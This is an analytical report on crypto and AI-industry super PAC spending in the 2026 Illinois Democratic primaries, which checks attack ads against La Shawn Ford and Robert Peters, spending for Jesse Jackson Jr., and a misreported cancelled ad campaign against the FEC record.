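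Neither Ford nor Conyears-Ervin raised much money. Austin Weekly News (2026), a West Side paper, put Ford's total at $495,000 and Conyears-Ervin's at $620,000. Two other candidates, Jason Friedman and Thomas Fisher, raised $2.5 million and $800,000. But United Democracy Project, the AIPAC super PAC, spent $4,968,000 on ads supporting Conyears-Ervin. Anthony Driver Jr., a union organizer, had the next most outside support, with union PACs spending $457,000 for him.

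Conyears-Ervin also had an A from Stand With Crypto, as The Intercept's *Crypto Spends Big in Illinois House Races* reported. United Democracy Project was already advertising for her on a large scale, so Fairshake had little need to do the same and spent its money attacking Ford. Together the two groups spent about $7.4 million to help her or hurt him, 15 times what Ford's campaign raised.

### What the Digital Assets and Consumer Protection Act requires

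The Illinois General Assembly's *Digital Assets and Consumer Protection Act* applies to businesses that exchange, transfer or store digital assets for Illinois residents, including businesses in other states. They must register with the state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation. The law doesn't cover people who trade directly with one another, exchanges that run purely on software, developers who only write code, or people who help run a blockchain network. It also exempts federally insured banks and merchants that only take crypto as payment.

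To register, a company must pay at least $5,000, submit its executives' fingerprints, and let the department investigate its finances and its managers' character. It must post a bond or fund a trust account for its customers' benefit, and hold as much capital as the department thinks its risks require. It also pays $150 for each hour of an examiner's time, plus a share of the program's other costs. A company that operates without registering risks a penalty of up to $100,000 a day.

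The strongest protections concern coins that a company holds for its customers. The company must keep enough of each kind of coin to repay every customer, keep those coins separate from its own, and not lend or pledge them. If the company goes bankrupt, the law treats the coins as held in trust for the customers, so the company's other creditors have no claim on them.

Before doing business with a customer, a company must also disclose its fees, any insurance against loss, whether the customer can reverse a transfer, and every service outage of the past year. It must give 14 days' notice of fee changes and run a toll-free line with live assistance. Before an exchange lists a new coin, it must certify that it has assessed the risks of theft, fraud and price manipulation and disclosed its own conflicts of interest. Customers can sue over violations of these rules, and a court may order the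 company to pay their legal fees if they win.

The law took effect when Governor Pritzker signed it on August 18, 2025, but companies have until January 1, 2027, to meet the customer protections and until July 1, 2027, to register. No company was required to comply with these rules yet when Fairshake's ads ran.

According to the Illinois General Assembly's record of *SB1797* (2025), the Senate passed the bill 39 to 17 on April 10, 2025, and the House passed it 76 to 38 on May 30, with one member voting present. The Senate accepted the House's changes 41 to 15 on June 1. Ford voted for the bill but did not sponsor it, and it would have passed easily without his vote. State Senator Robert Peters, who was running in the 2nd District, also voted for it.

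### Why a state vote mattered to a federal super PAC

Crypto companies have long opposed state regulation and prefer a single, looser set of federal rules, according to The Intercept. They object partly to duplication, since a national exchange could face a separate application, bond and team of examiners in every state that passes a law like Illinois's. The Illinois act reduces this duplication slightly by letting the department conditionally register companies that already hold New York's crypto license.

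The companies could also hope for less regulation from the federal government than from Illinois. The state's announcement of the law, IDFPR's *Gov. Pritzker Signs Historic Legislation to Protect Consumers from Cryptocurrency Scams* (2025), contrasted it with a Trump administration that "limits oversight".

Congress can override state law, and under the Illinois act, any part that conflicts with an overriding federal law stops applying. The industry could therefore still reverse its defeat in Springfield through a federal framework such as the CLARITY Act or a later bill. A House member who had already voted for state regulation was unlikely to help pass one.

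The law had some support within the crypto industry. The Illinois Blockchain Association (2026), a trade group, described itself as a proponent when it commented on the state's draft rules in June. It asked for lower fees for startups and for stablecoin reserve rules that match the federal GENIUS Act. The campaign against Ford reflected the priorities of Fairshake's donors, mostly large national companies and investors, more than those of Illinois crypto firms as a whole.

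Fairshake declined to comment to The Intercept, but the evidence strongly suggests that it opposed Ford because he had voted for a state crypto law. Ford had no record in Congress to object to. Fairshake also attacked Peters, who had voted for the same law, and AMBCrypto's *Crypto super PAC Fairshake moves to unseat Democrats over state crypto votes* linked both campaigns to those votes. Ford said Fairshake had targeted him "because I stood up for my people". Conyears-Ervin's A grade gave the group a second reason to oppose him, but she had several other rivals, and Fairshake attacked the one who had voted for the law.

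Fairshake may also have wanted to warn other state legislators who hope to run for Congress. If so, the warning had no obvious effect in Springfield. On June 16, three months after the primary, Pritzker signed a budget bill with a 0.2% tax on digital asset transactions, the first of its kind in any state, according to *Illinois Enacts New Digital Asset Tax* (Antevil and Salinas, 2026).

### The ads and the court record

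Fairshake spent most of its money in the 7th District early. Its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed on February 25, lists $38,930 for a mailing against Ford and a total of $1.62 million in the district. By March 6, AdImpact had counted $1.92 million, Forest Park Review reported. Austin Weekly News gave a final figure of $2,464,000, for two television ads and at least one mailer, and called it the most that anyone spent attacking a candidate in an Illinois congressional race. That can only be true of the House races, since Fairshake spent four times as much against Stratton in the Senate race.

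Like the ads against Stratton, Fairshake's ads against Ford did not mention crypto. They brought up a federal case against him from more than a decade earlier.

In November 2012, less than a month after Ford won reelection to the state House, a federal indictment accused him of using false information to get a $500,000 line of credit. Prosecutors alleged that he spent the money on personal expenses instead of rehabilitating a property he owned, according to Northern Public Radio's *State Rep. Ford Sentenced Six Months Probation On Tax Charges* (2014). The indictment had eight counts of bank fraud and nine of submitting false information, the Daily Herald reported. Each count carried up to 30 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Miller (2014) wrote in *The story behind the government's retreat in the LaShawn Ford case* that Ford was in effect facing the rest of his life in prison.

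But in August 2014 prosecutors agreed to drop all 17 felony counts, and Ford pleaded guilty to a new misdemeanor charge of filing a false tax return for 2007. He admitted misstating the cost of a Chicago property he had sold, which lowered his taxes by $3,782, according to Wisniewski (2014), in *Illinois lawmaker pleads guilty to tax charge*. In November Judge Rebecca Pallmeyer sentenced him to six months' probation and a $1,000 fine. ABC7 Chicago's *LaShawn Ford sentenced to probation* reported her saying she had little sympathy for people who don't pay their taxes, but that what Ford had done was fundamentally a mistake.

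Prosecutors never publicly explained why they gave up the felony case, as the Associated Press' *Rep. Ford To Be Sentenced In Tax Case* noted at the time. Ford's lawyers had asked the court to dismiss the indictment as racially motivated selective prosecution, and the deal came on the eve of trial, according to *Notable Cases » LaShawn Ford*, a page on the website of his defense firm, Durkin Roberts. A new prosecutor had taken over the case, Austin Weekly News reported. The selective prosecution claim, the change of prosecutor or weak evidence could explain the decision.

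The wording below comes from Austin Weekly News, which described the television ad, and from a letter Ford's lawyer sent to Fairshake.

| Wording of the attack | What happened |
|---|---|
| Ford "was indicted on 17 counts" | True, but prosecutors dropped all 17. |
| "The verdict? Ford convicted of tax fraud." | There was no trial. Ford pleaded guilty to one misdemeanor tax charge that was not among the 17 counts. |
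| Ford "used his power and position to try to hide his fraud and self-dealing" | The charges concerned a bank credit line and a tax return, not his work as a legislator. Ford's lawyer denied the accusation. |

The ad misled viewers mainly by the order of its statements. The voice-over repeated "17 counts" over a shot of the words written on cardboard, then went straight to "The verdict?" A viewer would naturally conclude that a jury had convicted Ford on the 17 counts. The ad did not mention that prosecutors had dropped them.

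The line about tax fraud is easier to defend on its own. A guilty plea results in a conviction, and the Associated Press used nearly the same words in its 2014 article *Illinois State Lawmaker LaShawn Ford Pleads Guilty to Tax Fraud*, though it called the offense "misdemeanor tax fraud".

Ford's side also stretched the facts. Ford told The Intercept that the group was advertising that he had been convicted of 17 counts. The ad implied this but did not state it, at least in the wording Austin Weekly News quoted. At a press conference in February, Davis said that the felony case was a lie and that "the judge said it was a mistake". The judge had been referring to Ford's conduct, not the prosecutors'.

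At the same event, Ford called the money behind the ads "blood money" and told reporters, "I am not a felon." He pointed out that he could not have kept his seat in the legislature or his real estate license if he were one.

### The cease-and-desist letter and the stations

On March 10, a week before the vote, Ford's lawyer Joseph Reyna sent Fairshake a three-page letter demanding that it stop the ads. He also addressed the letter to two Chicago television stations that had aired them. Forest Park Review reported that Reyna called the ads "false, misleading, and defamatory" and told Fairshake to preserve its records for a possible lawsuit. He wrote that "actual malice will be inferred" if the ads continued.

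To win a defamation case, a public official must prove actual malice, which means that whoever published a false statement knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Reyna's letter made it harder for Fairshake or the stations to argue later that nobody had told them of a problem. But a complaint from a candidate's lawyer doesn't prove actual malice by itself, since its recipients may reasonably believe the ad is accurate.

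A station's responsibility for a political ad depends on who is behind it. DWT's *What to Do With Cease and Desist Letters About Political Ads* (2010), guidance from a law firm that advises broadcasters, explains that federal law bars a station from censoring an ad if a candidate sponsors it and appears in it, by voice or image. The ban applies even if the candidate lies in the ad, and in return the station has complete immunity for anything in it.

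An ad from an outside group such as Fairshake doesn't have that protection. The station can refuse it or take it off the air, and the person it attacks can sue the station for defamation. To win, a candidate must still show that the station acted with actual malice.

This doesn't mean stations have to fact-check political ads. Lawyers' letters often cite a 1961 ruling on false advertising by the Federal Communications Commission, the agency that licenses broadcasters. DWT points out that the ruling covered commercial advertising and that the commission has repeatedly favored open debate over policing political claims. The firm advises stations to send the complaint to the ad's sponsor and ask for proof. If the dispute is over a candidate's position on a bill, the station can usually keep running the ad. If the ad accuses a candidate of a crime, it may be wise to pull it until the sponsor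 provides evidence.

Fairshake's ad accused Ford of a crime, so the stations had reason to be careful. But Fairshake could have answered a request for proof with the indictment and the plea agreement, and truth is a complete defense to defamation. Ford would have had to argue that accurate statements together gave a false impression. That is a harder case to win, and a court could hardly have decided it in the remaining week.

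Forest Park Review did not name the two stations or report a reply from either, and Austin Weekly News' account of the campaign after the vote does not mention any station dropping the ads. On March 6, Schulte (2026), in *Super PACs funding many political ads ahead of Illinois primary election*, had already told ABC7 viewers that Fairshake was airing "misleading TV and digital ads" about Ford's past. Axios had listed ABC7 among the stations running Fairshake's ads, so the station may have aired the attack on Ford that its own reporter called misleading.

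Ford said he would look into state legislation on ads that show candidates in "a false light", but he wasn't sure what Illinois could do. The First Amendment protects political speech so strongly that any such law would probably face a court challenge.

### Why Ford won anyway

With nearly 90% of the vote counted, Ford had 23.9% and Conyears-Ervin 20.4%, according to WTTW's *La Shawn Ford Declares Victory in Race to Replace Danny Davis* (2026). Driver was third with 11.3%, and CBS News' *La Shawn Ford projected to win Democratic primary* reported that none of the other ten candidates reached double digits.

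Ford's lead in the suburbs decided the race. In the unofficial count that Austin Weekly News published, Conyears-Ervin led in Chicago by 98 votes, 14,543 to 14,445, but Ford led in Oak Park, River Forest and the other suburbs by 7,720 to 4,462. The paper reported that, before the race was over, Conyears-Ervin told supporters that the city was "neck-and-neck" but that "in our suburban vote we are lagging behind".

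Ford had advantages there unrelated to advertising. For 19 years he had represented a state House district that included several of these suburbs and part of the West Side. Conyears-Ervin was city treasurer, an office suburban voters could not vote for. Chris Welch, the speaker of the Illinois House, also supported Ford and helped him in Proviso Township, just west of the city.

Davis had endorsed Ford in July 2025, on the day he announced his retirement. Ford called the endorsement "major", and it probably mattered more than usual because voters had little else to tell them which of the many candidates were serious contenders. Davis also stood beside Ford to answer the attack ads, so voters who heard about the old case could also hear their longtime congressman defend him.

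The crowded field also helped Ford. More than half of the voters chose someone other than the two leaders, so he could win without appealing much beyond his base. In the suburbs, many voters who didn't want Ford chose strong local candidates rather than Conyears-Ervin. Kina Collins, an activist against gun violence, finished first in both Oak Park and River Forest, according to the Wednesday Journal (2026). In Forest Park, Mayor Rory Hoskins took 20.5% to Ford's 21%.

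That also made Fairshake's job harder, because a voter whom the ads turned against Ford had 12 other candidates to choose from. In a two-person race, that voter would usually have gone to his opponent. Ford led by about 3,200 votes, so he could have lost if the ads had moved about 1,600 of his voters to Conyears-Ervin, but they would have needed to move twice as many if those voters had scattered among the other candidates.

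Still, 3,200 votes is only about a seventh of Ford's total, and his win doesn't prove that the ads had no effect. He might well have won by more without Fairshake. About a week before the primary, he said his own polling showed him ahead by at least five points, with 18% of voters undecided, and he won by three and a half. The difference is too small to show that the ads hurt him, especially since campaigns tend to release polls that make them look good.

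Ford won the general election in November. He takes office on January 3, 2027, two days after crypto companies must start following the Illinois law's customer protections.

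## The 2nd District: the "corporate pawn" attack on Robert Peters

Fairshake spent $817,066 against State Senator Robert Peters, who had voted for the same crypto law as Ford. Its mailers called Peters, who had joined the Democratic Socialists of America, a "corporate pawn". Unlike Ford and Stratton, Peters lost. He finished third with 12.4% of the vote, so far behind the winner, Cook County Commissioner Donna Miller, that the ads probably did not decide the race.

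### Ten Democrats for Robin Kelly's seat

The 2nd District begins on Chicago's South Side lakefront, includes suburbs such as Harvey and Dolton, and extends south to Kankakee, Pontiac and Danville. About four-fifths of the primary vote came from outside Chicago. Ten Democrats ran, and they agreed on much of their policy, according to *Crowded Democratic primary emerges in Illinois' 2nd District race*, Sheridan's profile of the field in the Chicago Tribune.

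Jesse Jackson Jr. was by far the best-known candidate. He held the seat from 1995 until 2012, when he resigned before going to prison for spending campaign money on himself. Miller, a county commissioner since 2018 and the board chair of Planned Parenthood of Illinois, ran as a moderate and called a $25 minimum wage "a little high".

Peters was a community organizer before he entered the state Senate in 2019, and he led the effort to end cash bail in Illinois. He had campaigned for Bernie Sanders twice and accused Israel of genocide in Gaza. Willie Preston, another state senator and a former union janitor, called himself the most bipartisan member of the Senate and opposed spending on migrants. Yumeka Brown, a commissioner of the regional water district, had a following in the suburbs.

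Four days before the vote, *3 frontrunners, millions in super PAC spending crowd Dem primary race* (Wall, 2026) treated the 2nd District primary as a contest between Miller, Jackson and Peters.

### Why Fairshake opposed Peters

Journalists attributed the spending to Peters's and Ford's records as legislators. Politico, as quoted by Capitol Fax, reported that Fairshake planned to spend at least $1 million each against the two, and said both had backed bills the industry opposes. The Intercept and Semafor also pointed to their votes for the state crypto law. Fairshake would not discuss its reasons with either outlet.

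Peters gave a longer list after the primary, in an interview for Illinois Public Media's *Why did super PACs spend millions lying to Illinois voters?* He said he had co-sponsored and voted for the crypto law, served on a task force that made recommendations on AI regulation, and spoken up for Palestinian rights. He thought three super PACs had put $5 million to $7 million into the race because they were "scared of me".

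His three reasons fit three different groups. His AI work may help explain why Think Big supported Jackson. He also favored limits on data center construction, according to Food & Water Action's *Peters is the Climate Champion in this Race* (2026). His views on Israel gave AIPAC's allies a reason to help one of his opponents. The crypto vote is enough to explain the opposition from Fairshake, which also attacked Ford after the same vote. Fairshake shares a strategist and a major investor with the AI network, but no evidence has emerged that it cared about Peters's AI work.

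Most of the millions he counted paid for praise of Miller and Jackson. Heartland Signal's *Donna Miller projected to win Illinois 2nd District seat* likewise described more than $6 million in spending "against Peters", but only Fairshake's share paid for attacks on him.

Fairshake clearly wasn't concerned about corruption itself. It ran ads against Peters about special-interest money and against Ford about an old bank fraud case, but it did not attack Jackson, who had an A from Stand With Crypto and was the only candidate in either race who had gone to prison for misusing campaign funds.

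### The mailers and the television ad

Fairshake began with mail in mid-February. In its February 25 filing, it reported two mailings against Peters at $41,027 each. The next day it bought $639,107 of airtime, and it sent two more mailings in March. With production costs, the total came to $817,066, the same figure Legis1, a site that tracks political money, gave for the period through July 31. Washington Monthly's *Crypto and AIPAC Are Corrupting Democratic Primaries* (2026) put the campaign at $1 million, which matches the plan Politico had reported but not the filings.

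The mailers said special interests had "bankrolled" Peters. They cited "nearly $140,000" in "corporate money" and a donation from a "hedge fund executive", Semafor reported. According to Washington Monthly, the television ad accused him, without explanation, of "smearing progressives" and said "a dark money super PAC" was flooding the race with money for him.

Peters told Semafor that the attack was "kind of insulting" to voters as well as to him. He told The Intercept that Trump's top donors had paid for the mailer because they wanted a "lapdog" in the seat who would let them avoid regulation.

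### Testing the charge

Semafor found that Peters had accepted the contributions that Fairshake's mailer named. On that narrow point, the mailer was more accurate than Fairshake's television ad about Ford.

But the corporate money probably did not go to his campaign for Congress. Federal law bars companies from giving to congressional candidates, but Illinois lets them give to candidates for state office, and Peters had been raising money as a state senator for years. In the congressional race, he had promised to refuse money from corporate PACs. End Citizens United (2026), a group that campaigns against big money in politics, cited that promise when it endorsed him on February 10, a week before Fairshake's first mailing. The pledge does not cover personal gifts from executives, so a check from someone at a hedge fund would not have broken it.

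Peters's description of his own fundraising also needs correcting. He told Illinois Public Media that he "took no corporate money" and that grassroots donors had entirely funded him. He may well have taken no corporate money in the congressional race, but he had taken it earlier in his career. He also cited 30,000 contributions averaging less than $21, which would total less than $630,000, but his campaign had raised $1.13 million by February 25. Unless he badly undercounted his small contributions, several hundred thousand dollars must have come in larger gifts. That is ordinary for a congressional campaign, but it contradicts his claim that grassroots donors entirely funded his.

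None of this makes Peters a pawn, which would mean that he did what his corporate donors wanted. Fairshake's mailers, as reported, did not cite a vote or bill on which he had. Fairshake apparently opposed him because he had voted to regulate an industry over the objections of its largest companies. Sanders, Elizabeth Warren and the Congressional Progressive Caucus's PAC endorsed him. Their endorsements don't prove that he is independent of his donors, but they came from some of the harshest critics of corporate influence in Congress, who had little reason to vouch for a friend of business.

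The claim about a dark money super PAC is even weaker. The ad didn't name the group, which may have been Progressive Promise, the largest outside spender for Peters. Progressive Promise (2026) reported that the group spent $210,000 on television advertising and production for him in February. A nurses' union PAC added $100,000, and the Working Families Party and another progressive group spent about $142,500 more. Outside spending for Peters totaled roughly $450,000, a little over half of what Fairshake alone spent against him.

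Fairshake's ad also did not mention Affordable Chicago Now, which had not yet disclosed its donors and spent about 20 times as much on Miller as Progressive Promise spent on Peters.

Washington Monthly accused Fairshake of "brain-breaking hypocrisy" over this ad. The accusation is fair, since a super PAC was complaining about super PAC money, but Fairshake is not a dark money group in the usual sense because it discloses its corporate donors.

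### Whether the ads held Peters back

Peters believes the spending hurt him in two ways. He told Illinois Public Media that his opponents' polling must have shown him gaining support once voters heard from him, so they acted to keep him from expanding beyond his base. He also said the size of the spending frightened progressive donors, which left him unable to pay for a reply.

Both public polls came before any of the ads, so they offer only limited help with the first claim. Lester & Associates surveyed 500 likely voters in July 2025, and Global Strategy Group surveyed 400 for Miller's campaign in early December. Isabel Miller (2026) posted the December results on Capitol Fax. The fourth column below leaves out the 44% who were undecided in December, to make that poll easier to compare with the election result. All figures are percentages.

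| Candidate | July 2025 | December 2025 | December, decided voters only | Primary result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donna Miller | 10 | 9 | 16 | 40.4 |
| Jesse Jackson Jr. | 21 | 24 | 43 | 28.9 |
| Robert Peters | 4 | 5 | 9 | 12.4 |
| Yumeka Brown | 11 | 9 | 16 | 10.1 |
| Willie Preston | 3 | 6 | 11 | 2.9 |

Peters polled fifth in December, but the margin of error was about five points, so he was effectively tied with everyone except Jackson. By March he had passed Brown and Preston. He and Miller were the only leading candidates whose share of decided voters rose, so the ads did not stop his support from growing, though they could have slowed it.

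Some evidence supports his idea that he had room to grow. Sheridan's *Jabs at Jesse Jackson Jr., Donna Miller* reports that every challenger to Jackson gained when Global Strategy Group read voters short biographies of the candidates, but Miller gained enough to take the lead. The campaign that paid for the poll had an interest in that finding, though the March result supported it.

Peters won 22.6% of the vote in the Chicago part of the district, according to the Chicago Board of Elections, and just under 10% in the rest. Voters on the South Side already knew him as a state senator, but many suburban and downstate voters probably didn't know him before the campaign, and Fairshake's ads may have shaped their first impression. He might have done poorly there anyway, because he lacked the money to advertise widely and Brown and Miller had held local office in the suburbs.

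Peters would almost certainly have lost even without the ads. Miller beat him by more than 23,500 votes. Even if every voter who chose Brown or Preston had chosen Peters instead, he would have finished behind Jackson.

It is unclear why Fairshake attacked a candidate who had last polled at 5%. It may have had private polling of the kind Peters described. Or, as with Ford, it may have wanted to warn other state legislators, in which case his poll numbers would have mattered little.

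His claim about donors is harder to check. Peters had raised more than $900,000 by January 1, over half of it from outside Illinois, and he raised roughly $200,000 more by February 25. That pace was close to his monthly average for 2025, so donors had not stopped giving by then, even though Affordable Chicago Now and Think Big were already advertising for his opponents. Fairshake bought its airtime on February 26. Any donors he lost because of the television campaign would have left in the last three weeks of the race, which these totals do not cover.

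Some allies did keep spending. The Working Families Party reported $100,000 in digital ads for Peters on March 6 and $12,500 in mobile billboards on March 12. Warren campaigned with him on the Friday before the vote. Their support doesn't rule out the effect he described, in which other donors looked at the race and decided not to give.

Peters had $188,509 in the bank on February 25, less than a third of what Fairshake spent on airtime the next day.

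### Miller's backers, and why her win suited the crypto industry

Miller had raised only $242,494 before the last quarter of 2025, Heartland Signal (2026) reported, but her total reached $1.3 million by the end of December. The Tribune compared her donors with AIPAC's by name and ZIP code and found that more than $856,000 of that total came from people who had previously given to AIPAC or an affiliated group. Most of that $856,000 came from outside Illinois.

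The pattern continued in 2026. A later Tribune analysis, quoted by Capitol Fax, found that past donors to AIPAC or its super PAC supplied about two-thirds of the $2 million Miller had raised by her pre-primary report. Matching names cannot show why someone gave, and Miller said her campaign was not coordinating with AIPAC. But WBEZ's *Cryptocurrency, AI join in $31 million super PAC blitz* (2026) reported that the station's own investigation had found AIPAC channeling individual donations to her and two other candidates. Jan Schakowsky, the retiring 9th District congresswoman, withdrew her endorsement of Miller over the issue in late February.

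Affordable Chicago Now, the AIPAC-linked super PAC, spent $4.38 million on top of that, more than twice what Miller's own campaign had raised. Its ads credited her with expanding health care, combating violence against women and challenging ICE, according to The New Republic's *In Illinois, a Deluge of Corporate PAC Ads Sold Populism. Wait, What?*

The unstated goal, the magazine inferred, was to defeat Peters. He was the most outspoken critic of Israel among the leading candidates, but Jackson led in the polls, and AIPAC had reasons to oppose him too. In a WBEZ survey that Heartland Signal summarized, Jackson supported conditions on aid to Israel, said Israel had committed genocide in Gaza and denounced AIPAC's support. Miller did not give clear answers. A group that wanted a reliable vote on Israel had reason to support her against both men.

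The money surely helped her, since only about a quarter of the district's voters knew her in December. She had other advantages. She told Wall that she already represented 27% of the district as a county commissioner and belonged to its largest voting bloc, Black women over 55.

The crypto industry benefited from Miller's win, though FEC filings show no spending on her by Fairshake or Protect Progress. She had an A rating from Stand With Crypto, based on promises to pass legislation the industry wanted, according to The Intercept. DL News called her "Fairshake-backed" after the primary, but the same article reported spending only against a rival.

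As with Conyears-Ervin in the 7th District, AIPAC's allies were already promoting Miller, spending more than five times what Fairshake spent against Peters. Jackson's A rating also meant that the industry could work with either of the two candidates who finished ahead of Peters, the one major candidate it had objected to.

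## The 2nd District: AI money and Jesse Jackson Jr.

Think Big spent $1.43 million on digital ads and text messages for Jesse Jackson Jr., who finished second to Donna Miller with 28.9% of the vote. On March 6, the day of his father's funeral, a rival AI group, Jobs and Democracy PAC, reported plans to spend about $1 million on advertising against him. It cancelled them within two days. The Associated Press later reported that the group had spent the money, but trackers based on the final filings show that it spent nothing in the race.

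### Why Think Big chose Jackson

The Chicago Sun-Times' *As artificial intelligence PAC supports Jesse Jackson Jr., his campaign welcomes AI* (2026) attributed Think Big's choice of Jackson to his public support for AI and the absence of any record of opposing it. He left Congress in 2012, so he had never had to vote on the kind of AI law that now divides legislators. Two of his opponents, State Senators Robert Peters and Willie Preston, had voted to regulate AI, and Peters had co-chaired a state task force on the risks and opportunities of generative AI. The newspaper did not say which bills they had supported, but it mentioned a 2025 Illinois law that limits the use of AI in psychotherapy.

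In a January 28 op-ed for N'DIGO, *Family Caregivers Can Shape AI into a Support System…* (2026), Jackson argued that AI could be a "lifeline" for people who look after relatives without pay. He said it could track medications, warn of changes in a patient's health and help with insurance paperwork. He wrote that he, his mother and his siblings had become family caregivers over the previous five years, and he promised to propose a Caregivers Protection Act if he returned to Congress.

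In the same op-ed, Jackson called for "proper regulation". He wanted AI companies and public agencies to meet clear standards against bias, misuse and surveillance, especially in communities of color, and he wanted caregivers to know what data the tools collected. Supporters of AI safety rules could agree with most of this. He did not say whether Congress should override state AI laws, the main issue for Think Big's parent, Leading the Future. He may have told the group more in private, but publicly he had shown it a friendly attitude without making a commitment.

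His record also doesn't explain why Think Big preferred him to Miller. She wanted the country to stay "ahead of the curve" on AI, and her platform supported "thoughtful federal regulation", which sounds at least as close to Leading the Future's position as anything Jackson had written. The county board she sat on had never voted to regulate AI. Think Big probably chose Jackson because he led early polls. Jewish Insider (2026) wrote that his strong local and institutional support could cause trouble for Miller despite her fundraising.

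The industry also had an interest in the race because Peters wanted limits on building data centers. Illinois had 164 in operation and 81 more planned, according to The American Prospect (2026). But Leading the Future does not list data centers among its core concerns, and it did not run ads against Peters.

Jackson was a risky choice because he had pleaded guilty in 2013 after prosecutors accused him of spending about $750,000 in campaign money on himself. A judge sentenced him to 30 months in prison. On February 11, Capitol Fax's *Catching up with the federal candidates* (2026) quoted a Fox News report that Leading the Future planned seven-figure spending to support Jackson and Melissa Bean.

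### The campaign's case for AI in poor communities

Jackson's campaign did not distance itself from the support. His spokesman, John Digles, told The American Prospect that "the AI economy is here" and that underserved communities "must not miss another economic shift". Digles told the Chicago Sun-Times that Jackson wanted the district to be "very first in AI", with trade schools teaching it and hospitals using it.

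This was a reasonable argument in a district that had lost out before. Peters, making a different point, said 40% to 50% of its residents were on Medicaid, public health insurance for people with low incomes. If AI creates well-paid work, a place with few technology employers could easily miss most of it.

Digles also accused "voices who claim to be progressive" of promoting "regressive fear" that would further marginalize the district. He presumably meant Peters, the leading progressive in the race. But a legislator can vote for AI rules and still want AI training and jobs. The Illinois law on therapy, for example, does not stop a trade school from teaching AI, and it lets licensed professionals use AI for administrative work. The accusation makes more sense as a response to Peters's position on data centers, because limits on their construction could deprive the area of some building jobs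 and tax revenue.

Digles said that AI must be "developed and regulated" to meet residents' needs. Jackson and Peters disagreed about how much to fear AI, but neither campaign proposed leaving it unregulated.

Peters objected to the source of the money, telling The American Prospect that AI and crypto super PACs were putting "a huge amount of economic power" into the hands of very few people. Some of those people had also funded Donald Trump's political operation. Greg and Anna Brockman, for example, had given $25 million to the super PAC MAGA Inc. Like Stratton in the Senate race, Peters could link an industry's ads to a president most Democratic voters disliked.

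### Where the $1.43 million went

Think Big's first two payments made up nearly 80% of its spending on advertising for Jackson. Its February 14 FEC report lists them as $555,568.06 each to Lantern Production Consultants, a firm in Sparks, Nevada, for producing and placing digital ads. One set of ads started on February 13 and the other on February 16. Transformer's *All Activity*, a dated list of spending by AI super PACs, shows two more purchases before the primary.

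| Date | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| February 13 | Digital advertising and production | $555,568 |
| February 16 | Digital advertising and production | $555,568 |
| February 17 | Text messages | $6,199 |
| March 11 | Digital ad placement | $277,828 |
| Total of these purchases | | $1,395,163 |

These purchases match the $1.4 million that IPM Newsroom reported for the period up to the final week. Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch*, Molly White's tracker of crypto and AI money, lists a slightly higher final total of $1,430,036. The difference of about $35,000 between that total and these purchases may come from a later report or a correction.

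Think Big does not seem to have designed the campaign around the 2nd District. The February 14 report lists two payments for Bean in the 8th District that match the ones for Jackson to the cent, with the same firm and starting dates. Josh Vlasto, a strategist for both Leading the Future and Fairshake, signed the report.

All the itemized spending was on digital ads and texts. Think Big reported no new purchases for Jackson between February 18 and March 10. In the same three weeks, Affordable Chicago Now, the AIPAC-linked group behind Miller, reported spending about $2.45 million. On March 11, when Think Big bought its last $277,828 of ads, Affordable Chicago Now reported another $1.06 million.

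### The $1 million campaign that Jobs and Democracy PAC cancelled

Jackson's father, the civil rights leader and two-time presidential candidate Jesse Jackson, died in February. Three former presidents joined the family at his funeral in Chicago on March 6. The Office of House Democratic Leader Hakeem Jeffries (2026) expected at least three dozen members of the Congressional Black Caucus to attend.

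That day, 11 days before the primary, Jobs and Democracy PAC reported independent expenditures against the younger Jackson. By early afternoon, Rich Miller (2026) wrote on Capitol Fax, in *Money, money, money, money… Money*, that the group was spending "almost a million bucks" against Jackson.

Politico's *Bobby Rush's voice gets AI boost in Jesse Jackson Jr. campaign ad* (2026), published three days later, gave the fullest account. It said the March 6 filing indicated that the group planned to begin $1 million in advertising. The Black Caucus criticized the group for announcing the campaign while the family mourned. By Sunday, March 8, a new filing indicated that the group was cancelling the spending.

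The American Prospect (2026) also reported after the primary that the group had pulled back a planned campaign, but said the caucus had warned it to stay out of the race altogether. If the only problem had been the timing, Jobs and Democracy PAC could have waited a few days and started its ads a week before the primary. It never did, which fits the broader warning better, though the group may also have decided that the damage was already done.

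The group had reason to care what the caucus thought because it needed House Democrats to vote for AI safety rules. The American Prospect reported that in the two weeks before the funeral, the group had also spent heavily to help Valerie Foushee, a Black congresswoman from North Carolina, in her primary. Jackson's brother Jonathan represented Chicago's 1st District in the House.

But on March 18, the day after the primary, the Associated Press reported that Jobs and Democracy PAC had "mounted about $1 million in negative campaign spending" against Jackson. CBS News carried the story, and Fortune ran it as *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois's Democratic primaries* (Brown, 2026).

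The final records contradict it:

- Transformer's *IL House District 02 Primary* lists $1.43 million from AI super PACs in support of Jackson and $0 in opposition.
- Transformer's page on Jobs and Democracy PAC has no spending on Jackson as of December 1, nearly nine months after the primary.
- Citation Needed puts crypto and AI super PAC spending in the district at $2.2 million. Think Big's $1.43 million and Fairshake's $817,066 against Peters account for all of it.

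The AP most likely counted the March 6 filing and missed the later one that cancelled it. This is an easy mistake to make with FEC data because the original report stays public after a committee withdraws the spending.

The story also said that both AI groups "opposed progressive candidates" who wanted heavy regulation. Neither group's final filings show spending against anyone in Illinois. Think Big did spend that winter against Alex Bores, a candidate in New York whom Jobs and Democracy PAC supported.

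A few of the ads could conceivably have run over the funeral weekend, but the group would have had to report their cost. Neither Politico nor The American Prospect described an ad. On the afternoon of March 6, a Capitol Fax reader asked whether anyone was running ads about Jackson's conviction, given how hard Fairshake was attacking La Shawn Ford over a much weaker case. Jobs and Democracy PAC may still have paid to produce ads that it never used. Its total spending through September 30 was about $1.6 million more than it has reported in independent expenditures, but a committee that size also has to pay staff, lawyers and consultants.

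### Why a group that favors AI rules would oppose Jackson

Rich Miller guessed that Jobs and Democracy PAC was targeting Jackson "probably because he's backed by the AI industry". That seems right, since Jackson had no votes on AI to attack and his op-ed had asked for some of the transparency and accountability that the group favors. The main difference between him and Donna Miller on AI was Think Big's $1.1 million.

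The Public First network, which includes Jobs and Democracy PAC, exists largely to counter Leading the Future. If candidates come to expect that accepting Leading the Future's help will draw $1 million of attack ads, that help becomes less attractive. Defeating Jackson would have served this purpose even if the winner had no particular interest in AI.

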